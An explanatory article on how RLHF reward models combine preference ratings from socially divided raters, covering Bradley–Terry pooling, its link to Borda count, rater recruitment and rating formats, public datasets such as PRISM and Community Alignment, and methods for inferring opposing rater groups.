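# Training reward models on preference ratings from socially divided raters

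## What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Human raters compare answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single score. The developers then adjust the language model, which engineers call the policy at this stage, so that its answers earn high scores.

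Raters often disagree. Some of this is carelessness and some is taste, but on political and social questions whole groups of raters may prefer opposite answers for reasons they would defend. The reward model still gives each answer a single score, so training has to combine the opposing ratings. In the standard method, a statistical formula determines how they are combined, without anyone openly making that choice.

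### From comparisons to a score

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the training process in three steps. First, the language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one, which makes one preference comparison. Second, engineers fit the reward model to a large collection of these comparisons. The reward model is usually also a language model, but its last layer outputs a number instead of words. Third, in reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model replaces the raters in this step because it requires far more judgments than people could supply.

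The formula in the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

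Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a single comparison, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

loss = −[C · log σ(z) + (1 − C) · log(1 − σ(z))], where z = r(A) − r(B),

and C is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. Suppose A leads by 2. A rater who picks A adds about 0.13 to the loss, and a rater who picks B adds about 2.13. The slope of the loss in z is σ(z) − C, the predicted chance minus what happened, so training moves the scores until predicted and actual wins balance.

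The formula also rests on an assumption about why people disagree. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) set out a model in which each answer has one underlying score, a rater perceives that score plus a random error, and the rater picks whichever answer then looks better. Under this model, two raters choose differently only because their errors differ. Conitzer and colleagues describe this assumption as one ground-truth reward that human preferences reflect "up to noise". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) divides the assumption into three parts: each person has a preference over the answer, the rating task captures that preference, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters differ.

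Random error is a fair description of disagreement among raters who misread a sum, but not among raters who hold opposing views, because collecting more of their ratings does not cancel out the difference. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this problem to the method's origins in control engineering, where a reward can have one clear meaning, such as the least energy a machine can use for a task. The desires of many people have no such common meaning.

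The formula doesn't identify the rater. The standard reward model is still a pooled one, which engineers fit to everyone's comparisons together without regard to who made them. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for raters' different scoring habits, observes that pooling fits an average rater who doesn't match any actual rater.

### A hundred raters and three answers

An invented example shows the effect of pooling. A hundred people, eighty from group X and twenty from group Y, judge three answers to a contested question. One answer sides with X, one sides with Y, and a balanced answer presents both sides. The table gives each group's average approval of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results of the pooled fit.

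| Answer | Approval in group X | Approval in group Y | Average share of comparisons won | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-sided | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% | +0.97 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 0 |
| Y-sided | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | −0.97 |

Every rater ranks their own side's answer first and the balanced answer second. So 80% prefer the X-sided answer to each of the other two, and the same 80% prefer the balanced answer to the Y-sided one. The reward model receives only these choices, not the approval figures.

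The fitted scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. By symmetry, the scores are s for the X-sided answer, 0 for the balanced one and −s for the Y-sided one. The X-sided answer wins 80% of its comparisons against each of the other two, so σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.6, which gives s ≈ 0.97. The fitted model predicts that the X-sided answer beats the balanced one 73% of the time and the Y-sided one 87% of the time. The true figure is 80% in both cases, but no set of three scores can reproduce all three pairwise results.

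Average approval across all hundred raters is 0.74 for the X-sided answer and 0.70 for the balanced one, which is close to a tie. But the X-sided answer has a clear lead in the comparisons, because each rater's choice counts once, no matter how strongly that rater prefers one answer. Compared with the balanced answer, approval of the X-sided answer is 0.2 higher in group X and 0.6 lower in group Y.

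Policy training then widens the lead. Developers usually maximise the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the policy gives the X-sided answer 66% of the time, the balanced one 25% and the Y-sided one 9%. If β is 0.1, it gives the X-sided answer more than 99.9% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term for this, preference collapse, in which majority views grow stronger in training and the variety of answers shrinks.

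A forced choice also hides that a rater may find both answers acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three answers separately, with three participants to a prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted at least two of the answers, and a rule that picks a single winner would have kept only one of them. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means Malaya and 1963 if one means the federation with Sabah and Sarawak. However, participants accepted the answer in 625 of 963 judgments, and unrelated decisions at that rate would also produce a figure of about 80%. The study is good evidence that people tolerate several answers to such prompts, but much weaker evidence that the tolerance follows cultural lines.

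### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the rater's identity as one case of hidden context, its term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other available answers. The win shares in the table above are Borda counts.

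As the worked fit shows, each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins when the loss is lowest. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly, and the scores shift if some pairs appear more often than others.

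Ranking answers by Borda count can give a very different order from ranking them by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off, perhaps 80%. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Including it would take a little of the majority's attention but could decide whether some of the others can afford college. Average benefit is therefore higher when the grant is included, but a reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives higher scores to answers that omit it. If users had rated benefit numerically, an ordinary least-squares fit would have recovered the average. The paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. It does not treat averaging as plainly better, since averaging gives more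 influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

They also tested the effect on real ratings, where the hidden context was the instructions given to raters. Half the comparisons in a public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then showed each model pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model's intermediate rate resulted from pooling the ratings, not from a deliberate choice.

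Borda count is one of several voting rules, and the choice of rule can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which Borda count ranks one option first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, ranks the same option last.

### Who was in the room

The mix of raters recruited determines which answer the pooled score ranks first. The X-sided answer's Borda count equals group X's share of the raters, the Y-sided answer's count equals the remainder, and the balanced answer's count stays at 50%. At 60 to 40, the X-sided, balanced and Y-sided answers score about +0.27, 0 and −0.27, which is closer together than at 80 to 20 but in the same order. All three tie at an even split, and the Y-sided answer leads when group X is the minority. No mix of these two groups puts the balanced answer alone in first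 place, although both groups give it 0.7.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count rewards raters for misreporting their preferences. In the 60 to 40 case, the forty Y raters could make the balanced answer win by claiming to like it best. Its Borda count would rise to 70%, against 60% for the X-sided answer, and the Y raters would get their second choice instead of their third.

Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Upwork and similar labour markets. These workers may not resemble the people who will use the chatbot. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the choice of raters matters in MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two crowdworkers agreed with each other, and so did the two experts, on 2,885 pairs. On 9.2% of these, the crowdworkers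 and experts preferred opposite answers. On the full dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how ties are broken. Some of the 9.2% would arise even if the two groups did not differ, since two unanimous pairs of raters from one divided population will sometimes disagree with each other.

The ranking of six language models was the same under either pool's labels because opposite errors cancelled in the averages. Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching pools would change a ranking of ten models. Reward models learn from individual pairs, where errors may not cancel, so Jha expects them to inherit the difference between the pools. The study did not test this conjecture.

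### Contested pairs in real data

In theory, a reward model fitted to the pooled individual choices reflects a split among raters. If all hundred raters had preferred the X-sided answer, the loss would keep falling as that answer's lead grew. With twenty dissenters, the loss is lowest at a lead of 0.97. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for this limit in real reward models in *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first circulated in 2024) and did not find it.

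The researchers used the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Leaving aside pairs on which raters had at most slight preferences, raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples by hand to find out why. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and vague prompts were a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. So most of the disagreement was neither rater error nor political, and the study applies to divided societies mainly by analogy.

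The team then trained reward models on both datasets and added two of the strongest public ones of the time. One of the team's own models, trained to predict numerical ratings from aggregated labels, scored pairs that divided raters much more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly favoured opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

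A second test checked whether a small gap could at least indicate that a pair is contested. It measured how often a randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing would give 0.5, and the single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label made little difference (0.438 against 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref). A likely reason is that a reward model predicts from the text alone, and the features that attract most raters to an answer carry little information about how many others dislike it.

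Later work qualifies the result. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on vote shares, so that a pair on which three of four raters chose A counts as 0.75, and compared them with models trained on majority labels. Vote shares gave smaller gaps overall. Disagreement therefore affects the predictions, but they are ambiguous because a predicted 73% may mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that most people firmly want A and the rest firmly reject it. For models trained on MultiPref, vote shares lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, from 75.9% to 71.7%, but raised it on a second test, PPE-P, from 57.1% to 59.3%.

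Changing the model's output has helped more. Zhang and colleagues raised their detection figure to between 0.58 and 0.65 with reward models that predict a spread of scores. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that automated judges predict the division of opinion better after fine-tuning on it than with prompting alone. Halpern and colleagues trained small sets of reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. These sets came closer to the real vote shares than the best possible single model that always backs one answer. In the invented case, four models with X's ranking and one with Y's would match the raters exactly.

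Halpern and colleagues point out that once a dataset drops the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit the same vote shares. For example, the three 80% majorities would also appear in a population with no group Y, if sixty raters held X's ranking and the other forty divided evenly among the four rankings that belong to neither group.

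## Collecting ratings that show who disagrees with whom

Developers can tell whether raters split into two opposing groups or hold scattered individual opinions only if the dataset records who gave each rating and people from different groups rate the same answers. They can rarely add rater identities or overlapping ratings afterwards, so they have to decide in advance whom to recruit, what to ask raters about themselves, how many raters see each answer and what kind of judgment raters give.

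### Whom to recruit

A sample can match the population's group proportions or include equal numbers from each group. A proportional sample estimates the population's average opinion directly, while equal numbers give a better estimate for the smaller group. Suppose raters accept or reject the balanced answer from the invented example, and 70% of each group accepts it. In a proportional sample of 100 raters, 20 are from Y, and the standard error of Y's approval (the typical gap between a sample's figure and the true one) is 0.10. With equal groups, 50 are from Y, and the standard error falls to 0.065. To estimate the population average from equal groups, the developer has to weight X by 0.8 and Y by 0.2. The standard error of that average is then 0.053, compared with 0.046 for the proportional sample.

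Political balance is hard to achieve. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They aimed for an even political spread, but 587 participants placed themselves on the liberal side and only 208 on the conservative side.

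Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used ratings of 21 language models to simulate how the choice of raters affects which model is picked. They repeatedly drew a small sample of raters, picked the model that sample rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. Smaller samples led to poor choices more often. Models chosen by samples of 100 white Americans suited the US population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative samples of 100, but suited non-white participants worse. The simulation only chose among finished models, and training a new model on each sample might have produced larger or smaller differences.

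### What to record about raters

Demographic questions are easy to ask and reuse, but they predict opinion only roughly. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the privileges of Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted the privileges to continue. A developer who inferred opinion from ethnicity would therefore misclassify up to 27% of them.

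An error of that size can change which answer a group appears to prefer. Suppose 27% of the raters labelled Y in the invented example hold X's views. The group's approval of the Y-sided answer falls from 0.9 to 0.68, while its approval of the balanced answer stays at 0.7. The group now appears to like the balanced answer best, although every rater in it ranks a one-sided answer first.

Party or political orientation comes closer to the division the developer wants to study, but it also leaves plenty of disagreement within each group. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on whether answers were toxic with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. To learn which side a rater takes on a particular issue, the developer has to ask about that issue.

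Asking raters which group they belong to lengthens the survey and creates a store of sensitive data. Asking before the ratings may also remind people of their side, while asking afterwards lets the answers they have just read influence what they report. Giving each rater a pseudonymous ID is much less burdensome, and it links all of one person's ratings, which is enough for methods that infer groups from the ratings themselves.

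### How many raters see the same answer

If each answer goes to five raters drawn at random from the 80/20 pool, the chance that all five belong to group X is 0.8⁵, or 33%. About a third of answers therefore get no rating from group Y. Many of the others get only one, which is too few to estimate the group's approval reliably. Even if 70% of group Y accepts an answer, a single rater from Y has a 30% chance of rejecting it.

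| Random raters per answer | No Y rating | One Y rating | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 11% | 27% | 62% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% | 93% |

Ali and colleagues randomly assigned an average of 3.1 raters to each answer. Since 19% of their participants were conservative, about half of the answers would have had no rating from a conservative.

Quotas avoid these gaps. If each of the hundred raters judges five answers, group Y supplies 100 of the 500 ratings. A developer who controls the assignment can give 100 answers one Y rating each, or 50 answers two each. But quotas require the developer to know each rater's group in advance, so they don't work for groups that can only be identified from the ratings.

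Having more people judge each answer also costs more, so the same budget covers far fewer answers. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 for 5,475 judgments, or roughly $1.10 per judgment, and each judgment covered five questions about an answer. At that rate, three raters per answer cost about $3.30 and ten cost about $11.

Having several raters judge the same item can be misleading if their groups aren't recorded. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example from a summary dataset in which 22 raters split evenly between two versions. The summaries were probably about equally good, but two opposing groups of eleven would have produced the same count. Only information about the raters can distinguish these explanations.

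Gooding and Mansoor also trained several reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The most accurate model was trained on comparisons with the full range of rater agreement, rather than only the highest or only the lowest. The result comes from summarisation, not politics, but it is a reason to keep some contested pairs.

Simulating the extra raters is cheaper. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model give ten judgments on each existing comparison and trained a reward model to score two answers further apart when those judgments agreed. They tested it against human estimates of how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On 106 pairs with several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63, though only three people supplied the estimates. The method may improve predictions of how evenly opinion divides, but the simulated judgments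 had no group labels, so it doesn't identify who is on each side.

### Choices, scales and separate approval

Forcing raters to choose between two answers is quick, but it makes indifference look like disagreement. If raters can't tell two paraphrases apart, about half will pick each, just as they would if two equal groups firmly disagreed. A "no preference" option separates these cases, but raters can also use it to avoid difficult judgments. Analysts then have to decide how to count the ties, a choice that greatly affected Jha's results.

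Graded ratings also record how strongly raters feel. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and stored its position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. Analysts can convert such scores into a ranking but can't recover the scores from a ranking. The researchers acknowledge that sliders take more thought to use, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

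Asking raters to accept or reject each answer separately gives less detail, but it directly measures each group's approval. In the invented example, it would show that the balanced answer has support in both groups.

Chua and colleagues used this format in their Malaysian study. Participants accepted more than one of the three answers in 225 of 321 cases (70%). Keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt discards 339 of the 625 acceptances (54%).

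Answer A won on 57 of the 107 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. Yet C had nearly as much majority support as the others. At least two of the three participants accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Part of A's lead may come from tie-breaking, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

One prompt concerned expressing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Training only on the winning answer would treat the second as a loser. The problem is less common under a stricter test. Only 23 prompts (21.5%) had several answers that all three participants accepted. The researchers assigned participants to prompts at random, without regard to ethnic group, so the acceptances can't show which answers had support across groups.

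### Approval, fairness or helpfulness

The question raters are asked can determine whether a division appears. Ali and colleagues asked participants to rate answers on helpfulness, toxicity, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. After adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and country, they found that conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals for sensitivity and emotional awareness. They found no significant political difference on the other three qualities, so a developer who had asked only about helpfulness would have missed the division.

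The political differences were modest. For emotional awareness the odds ratio was 1.27, so if a liberal had a 50% chance of giving a favourable rating, a comparable conservative would have a 56% chance. All the prompts concerned gender, so raters might still divide over how helpful answers about taxes or immigration are.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked what people want from a language model in general. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They gave an average score of 54 to having a model reflect their own values, and opinions on this varied widely.

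A question about approval measures whether raters would accept an answer, whatever their reasons. A question about fairness can show that a rater disagrees with an answer but thinks it treats both sides properly. This makes it useful for judging balanced answers, although the groups may also disagree about what counts as fair. Helpfulness ratings also reflect relevance and completeness, which can hide a rater's political reaction. Asking several questions separates these judgments but takes more of each rater's time. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the median participant needed about ten minutes to rate five answers on five qualities and complete the rest of the survey.

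### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk and colleagues built the public dataset PRISM to capture many kinds of people in conversations they chose themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presented Community Alignment, a larger public dataset from Meta in which many raters instead judge the same answers.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
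| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts | Written by each rater | Shared and individual |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Judgment | Slider for each answer | Best of four answers |
| Rater traits | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work and others | Balanced subsets use age, gender and ethnicity |

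PRISM can show what different people want to discuss and which models they prefer. Participants outside the US asked about abortion less often than Americans, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. But two participants rarely rated the same answer, so a gap between their scores may come from the answers rather than their views. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by finding near-identical prompts, such as a set about the existence of God from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Ratings still differed within such sets, but the models' answers could differ too.

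Kirk and colleagues list demographic questions about religion but not about party or political position, so the answers can be used to compare religious and irreligious raters, but not left-wing and right-wing raters.

Community Alignment can show how opinion divides over the same set of answers and whether the division follows traits such as country or age. It also has enough ratings per person to look for people who tend to choose alike. But raters choose only the best of four answers, not whether they would accept the other three, so the choices alone can't establish that two groups both approve of an answer. Balancing raters on age, gender and ethnicity doesn't guarantee a political mix either. If a political minority made up 20% of the raters, ten chosen at random would include two or more of its members only 62% of the time.

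Ratings can show that groups disagree about something only if the rated answers differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that people within each country differed widely over whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. Most models consistently gave secular answers that emphasised individual autonomy.

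Four answers sampled from a model in the ordinary way included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%. The researchers used this approach for three of the four opening answers in Community Alignment conversations. The drawback is that raters judge some answers the model would seldom give unprompted.

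### Effects on trained models

Ali and colleagues also tested how these choices affect a language model after training. Participants rated 1,761 answers from an uncensored model, which was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored these models' responses for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. Two human experts checked fifty responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average.

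Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but an answer's score is how much more likely the language model is to give it than it was before training.

The first experiment compared models trained on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers more favourably for emotional awareness, so their feedback may have changed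 the models less. GPT-4o-mini's scoring standard may also be closer to that of liberal or white raters. The participants didn't rate the trained models, so the experiment can't show whether each group preferred the model trained on its feedback.

Two further experiments varied the rating scale and how disagreement was handled. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the models before fine-tuning.

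| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale. But the researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original five-point ratings, and also dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. Participants who saw only two options might have answered differently.

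Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using only the most common rating. Some of that advantage may come from having about three times as many ratings to train on. Averaging and majority voting both give one rating per answer, so comparing them is fairer, and averaging still did much better. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Requiring unanimity left only about 15% of the answers, so its weak result is unsurprising.

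The last experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO has the model write several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding the second goal shrank that improvement by about a third.

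## Finding the opposing groups

A developer must assign raters to groups before comparing how opposing groups judge an answer. Raters can state their identity, such as a party or religion, or their position on the contested issue. The developer can also infer groups from the ratings alone by finding raters who tend to judge answers alike. These methods can divide the same raters differently, so an answer that appeals to both sides of one division may appeal to only one side of another.

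### Declared identity, stated position and inferred groups

Grouping raters by declared identity is easy to explain and audit, but some raters don't fit the labels. Among the Brazilian raters in the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues report that 12.1% preferred not to give a political orientation and another 15.6% said they didn't think of themselves in this way. A comparison of left and right leaves out these raters, as well as the 15.9% who called themselves centrists.

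Labels can also make opinion look less divided than it is. *Do two parties represent the US?* (2017) analyzed Americans' views on eleven issues in 2012 and found a wider gap between the average views of two inferred clusters than between those of Democrats and Republicans. Part of the difference between these two gaps comes from the method, since a clustering algorithm is designed to find well-separated groups, while each party includes people with varied views.

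Grouping raters by their stated position works well when a dataset covers one clearly defined issue, but it misleads when the issue has more than two sides or when raters split over something the question didn't mention. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, point out that people who share a political position may differ in how much they trust health agencies, mainstream news and official statistics. Two supporters of a vaccination programme could therefore disagree about an answer that relies on a health agency's figures.

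Grouping raters by their ratings can reveal a division that nobody thought to ask about, but it doesn't explain why the members of a group judge alike. They may share a political view, a language, a dislike of long answers or a habit of approving everything. A few survey questions can still help the developer work out what the members have in common.

### Principal components and k-means

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, asks participants to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, then groups people who voted alike. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026), Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which participants differ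 most, followed by the perpendicular direction in which they differ most. Each participant becomes a point whose two coordinates are their positions along these directions.

K-means clustering divides these points into a chosen number of groups. It starts with one centre per group, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its participants. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

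A table shows the calculation. Four raters from group X and one from group Y vote on the three invented answers and a fourth, long-winded one. A vote of +1 means approval, −1 means rejection and 0 means the rater passed.

| Rater | X-sided | Balanced | Y-sided | Long-winded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| X2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| X3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| X4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
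| Y1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.6 | +1 | −0.6 | 0 |

PCA first subtracts each column's average. This turns the balanced answer's column into zeros, so an answer that everyone accepts has no influence on the groups. The X-sided and Y-sided columns are mirror images, and PCA combines them into one political axis, with the four X raters at 0.57 and Y1 at −2.26. This axis accounts for 62% of the variation. The other axis comes from the long-winded answer, with X1 and X2 at +1, X3 and X4 at −1, and Y1 at 0.

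With two clusters, k-means puts the four X raters in one and Y1 in the other. The squared distances from raters to their cluster centres then total 4.0, against 6.0 for the next-best division. With three clusters, the total falls to zero because the X raters split by their preference for length.

The result depends heavily on which answers the table includes. If it included a second long-winded answer, and the raters judged it as they did the first, length would become the main axis. K-means with two clusters would then group Y1 with two X raters, because dividing people by length would give a lower total (6.7) than dividing them by politics (8.0).

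Filling gaps with averages can also hide a minority. If Y1 had skipped both one-sided answers, the votes of the four X raters would fill the gaps, and Y1 would appear to share their politics. Gaps are common. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. In those that kept adding statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of the statements available. Polis generally leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Grossi also notes that PCA was not designed for two-valued data such as agree and disagree votes.

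### Mixtures of reward models

Different raters often compare responses to different prompts, so their preferences don't form a shared table of votes. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits several reward models at once, one for each cluster of raters. It uses a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning raters to models and refitting the models.

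The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with that many reward models. Each model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability of each choice a rater made. The algorithm multiplies each model's probabilities for that rater and assigns the rater to the model with the highest product. It then retrains each model on only its assigned raters' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

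Suppose an X-leaning model scores the X-sided, balanced and Y-sided answers +2, 0 and −2, and a Y-leaning model reverses those scores. If a rater ranks the Y-sided answer first and the X-sided answer last, the three pairwise choices have a joint probability of 0.0003 under the X-leaning model and 0.76 under the Y-leaning one. If a second rater only chose the balanced answer over the X-sided one, that choice has a probability of 0.12 under the X-leaning model and 0.88 under the Y-leaning one. The algorithm assigns both raters entirely to the Y-leaning model, although it has much less evidence about the second. Other versions of expectation-maximisation preserve the uncertainty about the second rater by counting 88% of that rater's data towards the Y-leaning model and 12% towards the X-leaning one.

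Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on 60 simulated raters. OpenAI's GPT-4 made the raters' choices, following one set of instructions for 30 of them and a different set for the other 30. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed every rater in the correct cluster. The test shows that the method can recover distinct groups of equal size when the developer knows how many to look for. Real raters are less consistent, and in an 80/20 pool the minority's model has a quarter as much data as the majority's.

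The method also needs rater IDs, because vote shares alone can't identify the mixture of opinions.

### Matrix factorisation

Clusters hide differences of degree, such as that between a moderate and a committed partisan. Matrix factorisation gives each rater a position on a line instead. The social network X uses it for Community Notes, a system in which users write notes correcting posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

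The model predicts each rating as

rating = global mean + rater leniency + item intercept + rater factor × item factor.

Community Notes codes a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Leniency is a rater's tendency to give high ratings to everything. The rater factor and item factor are positions on the same inferred axis, and their product is positive when the rater and the item are on the same side. The item intercept is the part of an item's appeal that this match doesn't explain, and Community Notes uses it as a note's score.

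In the invented example, the global mean could be 0.5, with a factor of +1 for X raters and −1 for Y raters. If the X-sided answer has a factor of +0.4 and the other terms are zero, the model predicts ratings of 0.9 from group X and 0.1 from group Y, which match the groups' approval. The balanced answer appeals equally to both groups, so its factor is zero.

The algorithm receives no information about which side each rater is on. It starts with small random factors and adjusts all the terms to reduce the sum of the squared prediction errors and a penalty on large values. Raters who judge the same items alike end up with similar factors. The penalty pulls the factors of raters with few ratings towards zero, so a factor near zero can mean either that a rater has moderate views or that the model has too little data about them.

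### Low-rank reward models

Matrix factorisation learns an item's factor and intercept from that item's own ratings, so it can't score an answer that nobody has rated. Low-rank reward models can score unrated answers because they work from the text. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a small set of shared scoring functions to cover the main ways in which raters differ. Each rater has a weight vector, a short list of numbers that sets how much each function counts for that person. The rater's personal score for an answer is the weighted sum of the functions' scores.

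Suppose one function measures how far an answer favours X and gives the X-sided, balanced and Y-sided answers +1, 0 and −1. Another measures balance and gives them 0, 1 and 0. A rater with weights of 2 and 1 on these functions scores the answers 2, 1 and −2, which gives group X's ranking. A rater with weights of −2 and 1 scores them −2, 1 and 2, which gives group Y's ranking.

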